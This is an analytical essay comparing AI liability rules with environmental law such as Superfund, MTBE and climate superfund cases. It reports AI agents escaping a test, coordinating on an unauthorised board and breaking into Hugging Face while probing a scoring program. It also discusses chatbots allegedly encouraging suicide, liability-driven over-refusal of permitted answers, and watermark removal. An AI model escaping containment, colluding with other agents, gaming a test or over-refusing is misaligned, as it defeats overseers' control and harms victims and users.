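### The dose and the diagnosis

Suppose people ask a chatbot at what dose a common medicine becomes dangerous. Most of them want to avoid an accident, but a few intend to harm themselves. The developer can influence how freely the model answers by fine-tuning it on examples and by writing principles for its behaviour. Ramakrishnan argues that if the developer has to pay whenever someone uses the answer for self-harm, the developer will make the model refuse far more often than it should. Under negligence, the developer pays only if giving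 the answer was unjustified.

Suppose each answer a model gives is worth $5 to the people it helps and earns the developer 20 cents. One answer in ten million leads to a loss of $10 million, so the expected harm is $1 per answer, and answering does more good than harm. Under strict liability, however, the developer loses 80 cents on average each time the model answers, so it makes the model refuse. Under negligence, the developer isn't liable because answering is reasonable, so it keeps its 20 cents.

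Ramakrishnan's other medical example is a chatbot that helps doctors with diagnosis. If it makes up plainly false information and a patient dies, he thinks the developer should perhaps pay without proof of fault. But the chatbot might instead suggest a plausible diagnosis that turns out to be wrong, as a good doctor sometimes does. If it saves 100 patients whose illnesses doctors would have missed and misleads doctors about 10 others, the developer must pay for the 10 under strict liability and receives nothing for the 100, so it might sensibly withdraw the feature.

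The argument assumes that the developer cannot charge for the benefit. If users would pay $1.20 for an answer worth $5 to them, the developer could add the cost of the harm to the price and keep answering. Charging this way is difficult with a free chatbot or a flat monthly fee, and the developer cannot charge third parties who benefit, such as a child whose parent got the dose right.

Courts could also limit strict liability when the victim assumed the risk. Sykes suggests that the strict liability claim in the tank car case could have failed because the railroad had done so. A court might find that a user who knowingly takes an overdose also assumed the risk, but it could hardly find this of a patient whose doctor relied on a chatbot.

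Strict liability is predicted to increase refusals, but nobody has measured by how much. Developers seem aware of the problem. Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models, which Ramakrishnan quotes, contrast frank help with "overly cautious advice driven by fear of liability".

The argument is strongest against a rule that covers every harm. The ARCH Act would not apply to a single wrong diagnosis. But a chatbot that gives medical advice to hundreds of millions of people could conceivably cause enough deaths in a year to trigger the Act, while preventing many more deaths.

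### Why a leaking drum is different

A leaking drum of solvent helps nobody, so if strict liability leads firms to store their drums better, the public loses nothing by having fewer leaks. With an AI model, the same capability often does both harm and good. A model that finds flaws in software is useful to the company that wants to repair them and to the thief who wants to break in. If the developer removes that capability to stop the thief, the company loses it too.

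The contrast is weaker than it looks because the industries that produced the waste also made things people wanted. The firms in the solvent example made paint and electronics, and Superfund does not reduce their liability for that. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* points out that tunnels and mines depend on blasting, yet blasters are still strictly liable. Usefulness alone is therefore no reason to exempt an activity from strict liability.

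It matters more whether a firm can keep the benefit while getting rid of the harm. A paint maker can keep selling paint if it pays more for proper disposal, and its customers will cover much of the cost because they want the paint. A contractor who blasts rock for a public road can include the likely damage in the bid, and the government pays for it on behalf of everyone who will use the road. The developer in the dosage example has no customer to cover the cost in this way, and it cannot easily give the answer to the parent while withholding it from the person at risk.

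The Superfund law comes closest to Ramakrishnan's concern in its treatment of fertiliser. Farmers spread fertiliser on purpose because it does good where it lands, and the statute excludes this from its definition of a release, but it does not exclude the same chemical leaking from a tank. The statute does not give the benefit as the reason for the exclusion, so the parallel is only an inference.

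Some AI harms are much more like the leaking tank. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked another company's database, which Ramakrishnan mentions among the risks of AI development. The break-in did not benefit the public. Making developers pay for every such escape would raise the cost of testing, but it would give them no reason to withhold useful answers. Externalised benefits are therefore a much stronger reason to reject strict liability for what a model tells its users than for escapes.

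### Paying for benefits separately

Weil and Shavell would address an activity's benefits separately from its harms. In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, Shavell (2018) argues that when an activity benefits outsiders, strict liability combined with subsidies is "the right response in principle". Weil applies this to AI. Governments can reward useful work with grants, tax credits and prizes, and Congress has already set aside billions of dollars for them. Letting developers avoid paying for harm is also a kind of subsidy, but Weil considers it poorly targeted.

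He accepts that keeping negligence could make sense if strict liability would prevent more benefit than harm and the government had no better way to reward the benefit. But if a developer can make its model much safer without making it much less useful, he expects strict liability mostly to push the developer to do that. OpenAI, for example, already lets people who verify their identity use its models for riskier cybersecurity work. Strict liability might encourage more such checks rather than more refusals.

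Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change the incentive to refuse. Suppose the government gives the developer in the dosage example a grant of $100 million. Each answer still costs the developer 80 cents, so it takes the grant and keeps the model refusing. To change this, the government would have to pay more than 80 cents per answer, and only for such answers. It would then have to set other rates for diagnoses, legal advice and computer code. Ramakrishnan doubts that a legislature would pass such a scheme, and running it would take a great deal of expertise. He is not sure that anyone could work out the right subsidy even for cars.

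The government could instead reimburse developers after they lose a lawsuit. That might be easier to run, but it would amount to a public compensation scheme for AI injuries, and Ramakrishnan sees no reason to make victims sue to get that compensation.

His argument about incentives is the stronger one. A grant that does not depend on a model's answers cannot affect them. But negligence does not avoid the measurement problem, because a jury deciding whether an answer was justified needs some idea of the same benefits that a subsidy office would have to estimate. The jury does have the advantage of considering one kind of answer, after the harm, with experts on both sides.

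### Whether releasing a model can be careless

Weil's SUV example rests on the difference between how carefully people do something (the care level) and how much of it they do (the activity level). Ramakrishnan accepts that negligence rarely reaches the activity level in ordinary driving. If a careful truck driver takes a longer route to the grocery store because it is prettier, then hits a pedestrian, few judges would let a jury hold him liable for choosing that route.

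In a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil compares AI developers to the driver when their models cause harm that current science can neither predict nor prevent.

Ramakrishnan thinks this gets the law wrong, because releasing a model despite a serious remaining risk can itself be careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court said that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case, Lord Reid wrote that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play it there at all.

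Courts are lenient about the truck driver's route because society accepts the ordinary risks of driving. Ramakrishnan does not think society similarly accepts the release of an AI system that its maker cannot control. He thinks a developer that told a jury it had no way to reduce the danger would risk punitive damages.

He found no case in which an AI developer had tried that defence. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, claims that an OpenAI chatbot encouraged him to do it. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly and taken reasonable precautions. This is weak support for Ramakrishnan's view of the law, because developers can foresee and test for the danger that a chatbot will encourage suicide, while Weil is worried about dangers that nobody knows how to test for.

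Ramakrishnan and Weil disagree less about economics than about what judges and juries will do. In the earlier example, a release would earn a developer $6 million but carry $10 million of expected harm. If Ramakrishnan is right, a jury could find the release negligent unless it brought at least $4 million of benefits to other people. If Weil is right, the developer would owe nothing as long as it had taken the standard precautions.

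*Lance* only partly supports Ramakrishnan, because a model that helps millions of people is not too harmful for anyone to use, even if it carries a 1 per cent chance of disaster. The early AI lawsuits have not resolved the question either. In January 2026 the chatbot company Character.AI and Google agreed to settle five of them, including one of the first to get past a motion to dismiss.

### Drawing a line around dangerous capabilities

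Defenders of strict liability could limit it to "abnormally dangerous capabilities". A developer would then be strictly liable if its model designed a new virus for someone, but not if the model helped a criminal send emails faster. Ramakrishnan agrees that these two cases are easy to tell apart, but many others are not.

He compares three models. The first can carry out a long cyberattack on power or water companies by itself, the second can find weaknesses in sophisticated code, and the third can find them only in simple code. Each is more dangerous than the next, but there is no obvious point at which the danger becomes abnormal. A court would have to decide how much risk each model's ability carries and whether there was a good reason for releasing the model, which are the same questions it would ask under negligence.

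Ramakrishnan expects strict liability to become less attractive as powerful hacking models spread. If attackers can already get such models elsewhere, releasing another one adds little to the danger and may mainly help the people who defend computer systems. He concedes that nobody yet knows whether AI will help attackers or defenders more.

A legislature can spare courts from classifying a frontier model's abilities by tying strict liability to how much harm the model causes, as the ARCH Act from the Future of Life Institute (2026) does. The harm thresholds are arbitrary, but a court can apply them, as it can Superfund's lists of hazardous substances.

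The spread of powerful models creates another difficulty, because the Third Restatement excludes activities in common usage from strict liability, however dangerous they are. In April 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said other companies would soon match the hacking abilities of its newest model, and Chinese open-source models would have them within a year and a half. Ramakrishnan argues that as more firms build such models, building them will be harder to call uncommon.

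This is probably his weaker point. The trial court in the tank car case looked at how many people take part in an activity, and even fifty firms training models of this kind would be a tiny group. The argument would be stronger if a court counted everyone who runs a copy. As Ramakrishnan acknowledges, the argument also affects only courts, since a legislature can drop the requirement, and Shavell would have courts drop it too.

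### Treadmills and demolition robots

In *Rethinking Robot Liability*, Zachary Henderson (2026) criticises the broadest version of strict liability, which would cover all harm from AI. His first reason is that AI activities differ too much for one rule. For example, a treadmill with AI in it does not carry the same risk as an AI demolition robot.

He also thinks existing law will work better than its critics expect, because courts have long used negligence and product liability to deal with new technologies. He recommends field-specific legislation for activities that could cause a catastrophe, and he expects insurance to cover most AI harm that no existing rule makes anyone pay for.

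Henderson's last reason is fairness between victims. Suppose a careful human driver hits one pedestrian and an equally careful self-driving car hits another. If all AI harm fell under strict liability, only the pedestrian hit by the self-driving car would recover damages. Henderson argues that no current theory of tort law could justify two systems divided this way.

Weil and the Future of Life Institute can accept most of this, since they want strict liability for the most advanced models, not for treadmills. The law already treats similar injuries differently. A homeowner whose wall cracks can recover without proving fault if blasting caused the crack, but not if an excavator did. But that distinction depends on how dangerous the activity is, while a rule for all AI would depend on the kind of machine involved. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) also reject a single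 rule. They would use negligence, product liability, strict liability or special legislation, depending on the setting and the type of harm.

### When the behaviour is the evidence

Negligence has a serious drawback for victims, who have to prove that the developer was careless. Suppose a chatbot tells a psychotic user that he is right to think his mother is plotting to kill him, and he kills her. (A lawsuit against OpenAI makes a similar allegation.) Her family could probably find evidence of carelessness in the developer's records, but they would need time, money and expert witnesses. A developer that knows this can offer them a smaller settlement.

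Experts may also be hard to find. Ramakrishnan notes that many of the leading independent organisations that test models employ former staff of the large developers and rely on those developers for access to the models. Some of the experts probably still own shares in the developers.

His remedy is a behavioural malfunction doctrine. If the family shows that the model behaved in a clearly flawed way, the jury may find the developer negligent without further evidence of carelessness. In a stronger version, the developer loses unless it proves it took reasonable care. Courts already allow a similar inference under *res ipsa loquitur* (Latin for "the thing speaks for itself") when an accident is of a kind that ordinarily happens because someone was careless.

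Courts would need to decide what counts as a malfunction. Ramakrishnan suggests they could ask whether the behaviour would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it, whether it broke a clear expectation about safety, or whether it went against the developer's own intentions for the model. Encouraging a user to commit suicide would meet any of these tests. A plausible but mistaken diagnosis would probably meet none, so the doctrine would put little pressure on developers to withhold useful answers.

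One objection to strict liability is that victims who don't have to prove carelessness have less reason to investigate the company, so the public learns less about what went wrong. Ramakrishnan thinks it would be wrong to make victims prove carelessness for the public's benefit. He also expects them to investigate anyway, because evidence of bad conduct can bring punitive damages. The Raine family's complaint, for example, alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into one week.

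The doctrine would bring negligence close to strict liability for harms caused by malfunctions, which most resemble leaks because nobody wanted them. The main difference is that a developer could still escape liability by convincing the jury that it had been careful. Ramakrishnan wants to keep that possibility partly because it gives firms a reason to take precautions even against harms too large for them to pay for. He is open to strict product liability for egregious malfunctions, although it would not cover a model that did harm before the developer had sold or released it.

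Negligence would still leave some victims without compensation. If a carelessly built AI sales agent defrauds a customer, the customer probably cannot recover the money from the developer, because negligence law seldom protects people from purely financial loss. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts create a new duty to take care not to release agents that commit fraud or similar wrongs. Even with this duty, the victim would have to prove that the model caused the harm.

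## Tracing a harm to its source

Under both negligence and strict liability, a victim has to show that the substance or system was the defendant's and that it caused the injury. A laboratory may be able to trace the solvent in a well to a particular factory without being able to show that the solvent gave anyone cancer. With AI, the source is often harder to prove than the cause. A company may be sure that a chatbot-written email tricked its accountant into paying a fake invoice, but have no idea whose chatbot wrote it.

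A lot of pollution is harder to trace to its source than people often assume, and some AI harm is easier. They contrast pollution, which they expect to leave physical traces, with harm from software, which they expect to leave none.

### Matching oil to a tanker

Chemical tracing works especially well for spilled crude oil, because crude contains thousands of compounds in proportions that vary from one oil field to another. A chemist separates the compounds in a sample by gas chromatography and identifies them with a mass spectrometer, which sorts fragments of molecules by mass. The lighter compounds evaporate within days and bacteria eat many of the others, so the chemist relies on compounds that hardly change, especially hopanes and steranes, which are the remains of ancient bacteria and algae.

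Suppose the oil on a beach contains 1.8 times as much of one hopane as of another. If the ratio is also 1.8 in one tanker's cargo but 0.9 in a second tanker's, the second tanker is almost certainly not the source. The case against the first tanker gets stronger if a dozen other ratios match too, but it is never quite conclusive, because another ship may have loaded oil from the same field.

Matching works badly when several oils have mixed or when the oil has weathered for years. It is also much harder with gasoline, since refining leaves out nearly all of the heavy, stable compounds. An industrial solvent may be a single compound, and one factory's molecules are the same as another's. (Chemists can sometimes tell batches apart by their isotopes, but not reliably.)

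### Superfund without fingerprints

Courts decided early on that the Superfund law does not depend on chemical matching. The law might have failed if it had, because these hard cases are common at waste dumps.

In *United States v. Wade* (1983), the government asked the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania to make four manufacturers help pay for cleaning up a dump in Chester, Pennsylvania. The manufacturers argued that the government had to prove that their own waste was still there and that the cleanup had dealt with it. The government's experts admitted that nobody could say with certainty which firm had produced a given quantity of waste. The judge concluded that requiring the government to "fingerprint" the waste would "eviscerate the statute".

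Instead, the government had to prove that a firm's waste went to the site and that the site now contained the same kinds of hazardous substances. The release that made the cleanup necessary could even involve a different substance from someone else's drums. The judge noted that the manufacturers' reading would let a firm escape liability once all its waste had leaked out of the dump, and one manufacturer did argue this.

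In *U.S. v. Monsanto Co* (1988), the Fourth Circuit took the same view of a much worse site. Between 1976 and 1980, a waste company stacked more than 7,000 drums on four acres near Columbia, South Carolina, without keeping an inventory. The drums rusted and their contents mixed. In 1977, leaking chemicals reacted with rainwater and formed a toxic cloud that hospitalized twelve firemen. After an explosion two years later, the site manager could not identify what had exploded.

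Three manufacturers who had sent waste to the site argued that the government had to link their particular waste to the harm. The court held that chemical similarity was enough unless a manufacturer could prove that its own waste had left the site before the release. It assumed that Congress had known how hard such waste is to trace, and had made "the defendant who profited" disprove causation. The manufacturers claimed that their waste had gone to other sites, but they had little evidence for this, and a cleanup contractor had logged drums with their labels. The court upheld the ruling that they and the landowners were jointly liable for $1.8 million.

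The Fifth Circuit later collected rulings by three other appeals courts to the same effect. The government must still connect each firm to the site. ELR's *United States v. Wade* (1984) summarises a later ruling in the Chester case, in which the court said it is not enough to show that a firm used a suspect waste hauler and cannot account for all its waste. According to ELR's *United States v. Alcan Aluminum Corp* (1993), the Second Circuit allowed a firm to escape liability by proving that its waste had added no more than background contamination and could not become concentrated. Courts disagree about how much causation a private party must prove when it sues another, as Barnes & Thornburg's *Sidestepping issues of causation and constituent ingredients in northern Illinois* points out.

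Superfund's success therefore depended less on waste being traceable than the usual contrast with AI implies. Investigators did much of the tracing with labels and haulers' records, and Congress and the courts stopped requiring the rest. A legislature could similarly relax the proof required for AI harms. Suppose police seize a hacker's computer and find two open-weight models on it, both capable of the attack. A rule like the one in *Wade* would make both developers liable without proof of which model the hacker used. But most AI harms have no equivalent of the dump, where an investigator can find out who contributed. Superfund also relaxed the proof only for public costs such as cleanup, so it is a poor precedent for making a developer pay for a stranger's death.

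### A 23 per cent chance

People who fall ill near a dump have to prove causation in the ordinary way, and chemistry seldom helps, since a tumour rarely shows what caused it. Courts often turn to studies of groups instead. RR, the relative risk, is the exposed group's risk of the disease divided by the unexposed group's. If nothing else differs between the groups, the probability that the exposure caused an exposed person's illness is:

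probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

If 10 people in 1,000 get a disease without exposure and 15 in 1,000 get it with exposure, the relative risk (RR) is 1.5. Five of the 15 cases are extra, so the probability that exposure caused any given case among the 15 is one third. At an RR of 2, half the cases are extra and the probability is 50 per cent. A civil claimant normally has to show that causation is more likely than not, so some American courts look for an RR above 2. When the Ninth Circuit reconsidered *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* in 1995, it required evidence that a morning sickness drug had more than doubled the risk of birth defects.

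The same arithmetic could apply to AI. Suppose hackers break into 100 hospitals a year, and a new model raises successful attacks by 30 per cent, to 130. RR is 1.3, so the probability that the model was responsible for any one attack is 0.3 / 1.3, or about 23 per cent. If each attack costs $1 million, the model has caused $30 million of damage. But if the hospitals have only this statistic, none can show that its own attack was more likely than not one of the extra 30, so the developer pays nothing, even under strict liability.

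The more-likely-than-not threshold can also make a developer pay too much. If each attack does $1 million of damage and the model raises the number of attacks from 100 to 250, the probability that it caused any given attack is 60 per cent. All 250 hospitals can therefore win, and the developer pays $250 million for $150 million of damage. One solution is to pay each victim in proportion to the probability. If the model raised attacks from 100 to 130, each of the 130 hospitals would recover about $230,000, for a total equal to the $30 million of damage the model caused. American courts seldom do this for injuries that have already happened.

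The epidemiologist Sander Greenland has argued since the 1980s that the formula can understate causation, because an exposure may bring forward an illness that would have come later anyway. The formula also gives every victim the same probability, even if one smoked and another did not.

A reliable relative risk (RR) would probably be harder to estimate for AI than for pollution. Researchers can compare towns with clean and contaminated water, but there is no comparable group of hospitals that hackers with AI cannot reach. The RR also depends on what the model is compared with. If a rival's model was just as useful to hackers, withdrawing this one might have prevented hardly any attacks, and its RR would be close to 1. Each developer could then argue that hackers would have used another developer's model instead.

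### Mixed gasoline and shares of the blame

Courts have dealt with this kind of blame-shifting before. In the 1990s, American refiners added the chemical MTBE to gasoline to make it burn more cleanly. MTBE dissolves easily in water, so leaks from filling stations spread into wells and made the water taste foul. Refiners shared pipelines and storage tanks, so the gasoline in any one station's tank could have come from many of them, and no test could separate their contributions.

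In 2005 Judge Shira Scheindlin, who handled many of the MTBE cases in New York, set out a "commingled product" theory. Under this theory, a court can treat every supplier's product as a cause if the products were completely blended when and where the harm occurred and the blend caused a single injury. A supplier avoids liability if it proves that its product was not in the blend. The theory is physically plausible because some of each refiner's gasoline probably did reach the well.

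Juries still had to decide how much each refiner should pay. New York City sued Exxon Mobil over wells in Queens, and in 2009 a jury put the total damage at $250.5 million. It subtracted $70 million for existing pollution, then 42 per cent of the remainder for other companies' contributions, leaving Exxon with about $105 million. In 2013 a New Hampshire jury ordered Exxon to pay about $236 million for contamination across the state, based on the company's share of the gasoline market, which was just under 29 per cent.

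Vermont and New York went further in 2024 with climate superfund laws, which make large fossil fuel companies pay towards the cost of adapting to climate change. New York's law applies to companies responsible for more than 1 billion tons of greenhouse gas emissions between 2000 and 2024. According to Mondaq's *U.S. District Court Strikes New York Climate Change Superfund Act* (2026), those companies would pay a total of $75 billion over 25 years, and a state department would calculate each company's share of the emissions and the cost. A company with 5 per cent of the covered emissions would owe $3.75 billion, or $150 million a year, however careful it had been.

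Vermont's law covers three decades of emissions, starting in January 1995. By early 2025, the state treasurer had not announced a total but had asked for expert advice on how to calculate each company's "relative share" of the state's losses, according to Reason's *Lawsuit Challenges Vermont Climate Program* (2025).

Under these laws nobody has to trace a flooded subway station to a particular oil company. Charging each company for its share of emissions makes physical sense because carbon dioxide spreads through the atmosphere, so a ton does the same damage whoever emitted it. But that leaves open who should count as the emitter. The business groups that sued Vermont object that its law penalises producers and ignores the people around the world who burn the fuel.

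New York's law is blocked. On 31 August 2026 Judge Brenda Sannes ruled that the federal Clean Air Act overrides it and that charging companies for emissions abroad would intrude on foreign policy. She relied on a 2021 decision in which the Second Circuit rejected New York City's climate claims against oil companies. Patrick Parenteau, a law professor interviewed in Mother Jones' *A federal judge just killed New York's $75 billion climate bill* (2026), thinks the 2021 decision did not bind her. On 23 September Judge Kevin Castel reached the same result in a second case and barred the state from enforcing the law.

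New York appealed in both cases on 23 October (Legal 500, *New York Defendants To Appeal Decisions Striking Down New York’s Climate Change*, 2026). Vermont's law remains in effect while a court considers a challenge to it, according to Mondaq's *Second Decision To Block New York Climate Change Superfund Act Issued* (2026). Both laws may depend on *Suncor v. Boulder County*, a Supreme Court case about whether federal law blocks state claims for climate damage. *How 3 Pending Cases May Reshape State GHG Liability Rules* (Andrée, Christensen and Paul, 2026) described that decision as still pending on 20 November.

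Neither judge decided whether charging by share is fair. Sannes left open the claims that the law was an excessive fine or an unlawful taking of property, and Castel did not need to reach similar arguments in his case. They ruled against New York's climate fund mainly because of the Clean Air Act, which has no obvious counterpart for AI. A state AI fund might therefore survive, although charging foreign developers could raise the foreign policy problem again.

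An AI firm's share is much less clear. A state could divide the bill by revenue, number of users or computing power used in training, but none of these would measure danger the way tons of emissions measure a contribution to warming. Suppose one developer handles 60 per cent of all AI requests and blocks nearly every attempt at fraud, while another handles 5 per cent and blocks none. A charge based on use would make the first pay twelve times as much as the second, even though the second may have helped with most of the fraud. The charge would also give neither developer a reason to improve its safeguards. And no one can count the requests that people send to open-weight models on their own machines.

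Dividing liability by market share worked better for DES, a pregnancy drug that many companies made to the same formula. Ramakrishnan cites the DES cases as the best-known example of courts relaxing proof of causation. Each company's pills carried roughly the same risk, so its sales were a fair guide to the harm it did. AI models are not interchangeable in this way, so market share would be a crude basis for dividing the cost of a particular disaster. It might still be tolerable for a diffuse cost that every developer adds to, such as helping banks cope with more convincing fraud.

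### What the logs showed at Hugging Face

For hosted models, shares or group statistics may be unnecessary because the developer can log the account, the time, the user's request, the model's answer and any action an agent took. Chemical tests give less detail. At best, they can identify where the oil came from, but they can't explain why the captain was on that course.

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and data, shows how much investigators can learn. The attack took place between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that the attack had probably been carried out by its agents, which it had been running in a test of hacking skills. OpenAI gave its account in August in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

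METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published an independent investigation in the same month. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

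The investigators could say whose agents had attacked, roughly how many took part and how they had coordinated, which is far more than the Fourth Circuit knew about the drums in South Carolina. There was also little doubt about causation, since the agents broke in without a human hacker as an intermediary.

But that case was unusually easy to trace, because OpenAI was running the agents itself, admitted that they were probably responsible and published a report. A developer that fears a lawsuit might disclose less, and victims usually have to go to court to get its logs. Some developers may have deleted their logs by then, partly because users reasonably want privacy. A careful criminal can also split the work across several accounts and several companies' models, so that no single log contains anything alarming.

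Even a complete record may not settle what caused the harm. In the lawsuit over Adam Raine's suicide, both sides can read what he and the chatbot wrote to each other. But OpenAI alleges in its answer to the complaint that he was already mentally ill, and a chat log cannot show what he would have done without the chatbot. The hospitals in the earlier example would have a similar difficulty, because a log might prove that a hacker got the attack code from a particular model, but not that the hacker would have failed without it.

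### Watermarks and family resemblance

If someone runs an open-weight model privately, the developer has no log of its use. An investigator may have only the output, such as a threatening letter or a piece of malicious code.

A watermark could in principle identify the model from its text. In a common design, the program uses a secret key to divide possible next words into two lists, and makes the model choose slightly more often from one of them. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone with the key can count how many words are on the favoured list. In a 200-word text without a watermark, about 100 words should be on that list, and the probability of finding 130 or more is roughly one in 90,000.

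With an open-weight model, however, the user controls the program that picks the words and can leave the watermark out. Researchers have tried building watermarks into the weights instead. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen et al., 2025) tested the existing methods and found that the marks did not reliably survive common changes to a model, such as fine-tuning or merging it with another. *UnMarker* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2025) describes an attack on image watermarks that needs no knowledge of how the watermark works. Among the more robust type of watermark tested, the attack cut the best detection rate to 43 per cent. Watermarks that determined users can remove will mostly identify people who weren't trying to avoid being traced.

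Investigators do better when they have the model itself and want to know which developer's model it came from. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) gave pairs of models the same prompts and checked whether their answers agreed more often than those of unrelated models. The test needs no access to the weights. On two collections totalling more than 600 models, 90 to 95 per cent of the models it flagged as derived from another really were, and it found 80 to 90 per cent of the derived models.

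Those rates might meet a civil court's standard of "more likely than not", at least with some supporting evidence. If an investigator screened thousands of mostly unrelated models, though, a larger share of the matches would be false. The models tested were also small, with at most 4 billion weights each.

Tracing is much easier with access to the models' weights. In *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), Zhu, Ahmed, Kuditipudi and colleagues compared the weights of all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every pair with a shared origin.

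These tests are the closest AI equivalent to matching hopanes, and they have a similar limit. They can show that a fraudster's model descends from a certain developer's model, but the investigator must first find the fraudster's model. Even then, a match would not prove that the model wrote the email used to empty someone's bank account.

### How courts cope with doubt

Under negligence, the victim must also prove that the careless part of the developer's conduct caused the injury, which lawyers call tortious-aspect causation. Suppose a developer skips a month of safety tests and its model then gives someone dangerous medical advice. The victim must show both that the advice did the damage and that the missing tests would have led the developer to fix the model or hold it back. Weil argues that the second part will often be impossible to prove because nobody can follow what happens inside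 the model. He counts this as a reason for strict liability, which does not require that proof.

Ramakrishnan replies that courts already relax the requirement when it would defeat a class of deserving claims. If a manufacturer fails to warn of a danger, for example, many courts presume that the victim would have heeded a warning. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi went further, reasoning that a jury may conclude that a negligent act caused an accident if the act was negligent because it made that kind of accident more likely. That reasoning would cover the skipped tests well.

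Judges are also more willing to find causation when the defendant has behaved badly. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain made no attempt to rescue a sailor who had fallen overboard and was last seen more than five hours earlier. The sailor had probably drowned already, or at least nobody could show otherwise, but the court awarded full damages.

Ramakrishnan thinks victims of AI harm will need courts to be lenient about causation, for instance when it is unclear whether a model made the difference in an attack on a power grid. He expects that under strict liability, judges will either keep considering the developer's carelessness without admitting it or, more speculatively, become stricter about causation and dismiss more cases.

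He is persuasive about the skipped tests, but his examples help less when a victim cannot tell whose model caused the harm. The captain's identity was never in doubt. The DES cases involved unknown makers, but they relied on the pills being alike. When a privately run model causes harm, neither negligence nor strict liability helps the victim much until someone finds the machine the model ran on.

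### Reasons not to look

Developers also decide how much evidence there will be for investigators to find. A company that tests its model for dangerous behaviour may create evidence that a future plaintiff can use to show that the model can cause the harm and that the company knew. Proof that it knew can lead to punitive damages. The company can avoid creating this evidence by not running the test. Ramakrishnan points out that makers of toxic substances have long faced the same temptation not to test.

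He thinks the temptation may be stronger for AI because regulators can require tests and reports from chemical firms and carmakers, while AI developers face no comparable rules. This is a little overstated, since he notes elsewhere that California and New York have passed laws requiring the largest developers to adopt safety protocols. But society depends unusually heavily on these companies to discover what their models can do, because they employ so many of the experts.

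Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would at most partly remove a developer's reasons to hide evidence. The developer would have less reason to hide carelessness, since the victim would not have to prove it. But evidence of bad conduct would still increase punitive damages and awards for pain and suffering. Proof of causation would also do the developer more damage, because the victim would not have to prove anything else.

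He gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. Suppose a hosted release would cause $10 million of expected harm, and victims could trace 90 per cent of it to the developer. Publishing the weights would cause $30 million, but victims could trace only 20 per cent. Under strict liability, the developer expects to pay $9 million for the hosted release and $6 million for the open one, so it has a financial reason to choose the release that does three times the harm. Under negligence, it would pay nothing for a careful hosted release, but would still pay $6 million for the open one if juries decided it had no good reason to publish the weights.

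The argument depends on juries seeing open release as careless, and many people would defend open release as useful to researchers and small firms. Punitive damages could also restore some of the missing pressure on developers under strict liability. Even so, the result is awkward for supporters of strict liability, because the rule rewards a developer for making its model's harm harder to trace.

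In the South Carolina case, the manufacturers had to prove that their waste was gone, and they couldn't because records were missing. Similarly, a legislature could require courts to presume that a hosted model caused the harm if its developer kept no usable logs. This would give developers a reason to keep records, though it would somewhat reduce users' privacy. It wouldn't affect open-weight models, whose developers never had the logs, unless the law also treated publishing the weights as a choice not to keep logs.

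Ramakrishnan suggests other penalties. A developer that loses a lawsuit could owe extra damages if it had failed to look for the harm and disclose it, or had not hired independent investigators. Directors who had not hired such investigators could be personally liable after a catastrophe. He doubts that these penalties would fully offset the incentive to stay ignorant, and concludes that the law must require developers to investigate their risks and give independent parties the power to check. In 2024 he wrote that detailed regulation of AI might be premature, but he has changed his mind because highly dangerous capabilities are now emerging.

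## Harms that pass through a user's decision

A drum of solvent can rust through without any human decision, but much AI harm happens only because a person acted on what a model wrote. Even a victim with a complete record of the conversation may therefore be told that the user caused the damage. Polluters have made similar arguments for decades, because the actions of haulers, tenants, vandals and customers often come between a chemical company's conduct and the contamination. The result depends mostly on what the company was doing. A firm that stores or disposes of hazardous waste usually remains liable whatever the intermediary does, while a firm that sells a useful product usually does not.

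### When a stranger opens the valve

Suppose vandals break into a metal-plating shop at night and open a tank of acid. The shop's owner can try the third-party defence. Under the U.S. Code, the owner has to prove four things:

- the vandals' act was the only cause of the release and the damage;
- the vandals were not its employees or agents, and did not act in connection with any contract with it, direct or indirect;
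- it took due care with the acid, considering how dangerous the acid was;
- it took precautions against what such people might foreseeably do.

The owner might succeed with this defence if the shop had a fence, good locks and an alarm, but would probably lose if the gate had been broken for a month and teenagers often wandered in. Defendants have seldom won with this defence, according to *Acts of God, War, and Third Parties* (2015).

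Two of the four conditions concern care, so when a stranger causes the release, the strict liability statute comes close to a negligence rule, except that the defendant has to prove it was careful.

The condition about contracts would matter most for AI. EPA's *Defenses to and Exemptions from Superfund Liability* describes the defence as covering only third parties with whom the firm has no contractual relationship. (The statute makes a small exception for ordinary rail freight.) People who use a hosted model normally accept the developer's terms first, so if a legislature copied this clause into an AI law, a developer probably could not blame its own customers, however careful it had been. This is an inference from the wording, and courts have sometimes read the clause more narrowly. In the Lashins Arcade case, the Second Circuit let a shopping centre's owner use the defence even though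 it had bought the property under a contract, because the sale had nothing to do with the solvent that a tenant had dumped years before. A developer's terms of use would be harder to treat as unrelated to the harm, since they govern how the customer may use the model. A thief who steals the weights has no contract with the developer, so the developer could at least argue that it had guarded them well.

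### The maker of the dry-cleaning machine

A seller rarely needs the third-party defence, because it seldom belongs to any of the four liable classes. It is most likely to fall into the class of firms that arranged for the disposal of a hazardous substance. In *Burlington Northern & Santa Fe Railway Co. v. United States* (2009), the Supreme Court limited that class to firms that intend the disposal, so Shell was not liable for a distributor's repeated pesticide spills, even though it knew about them.

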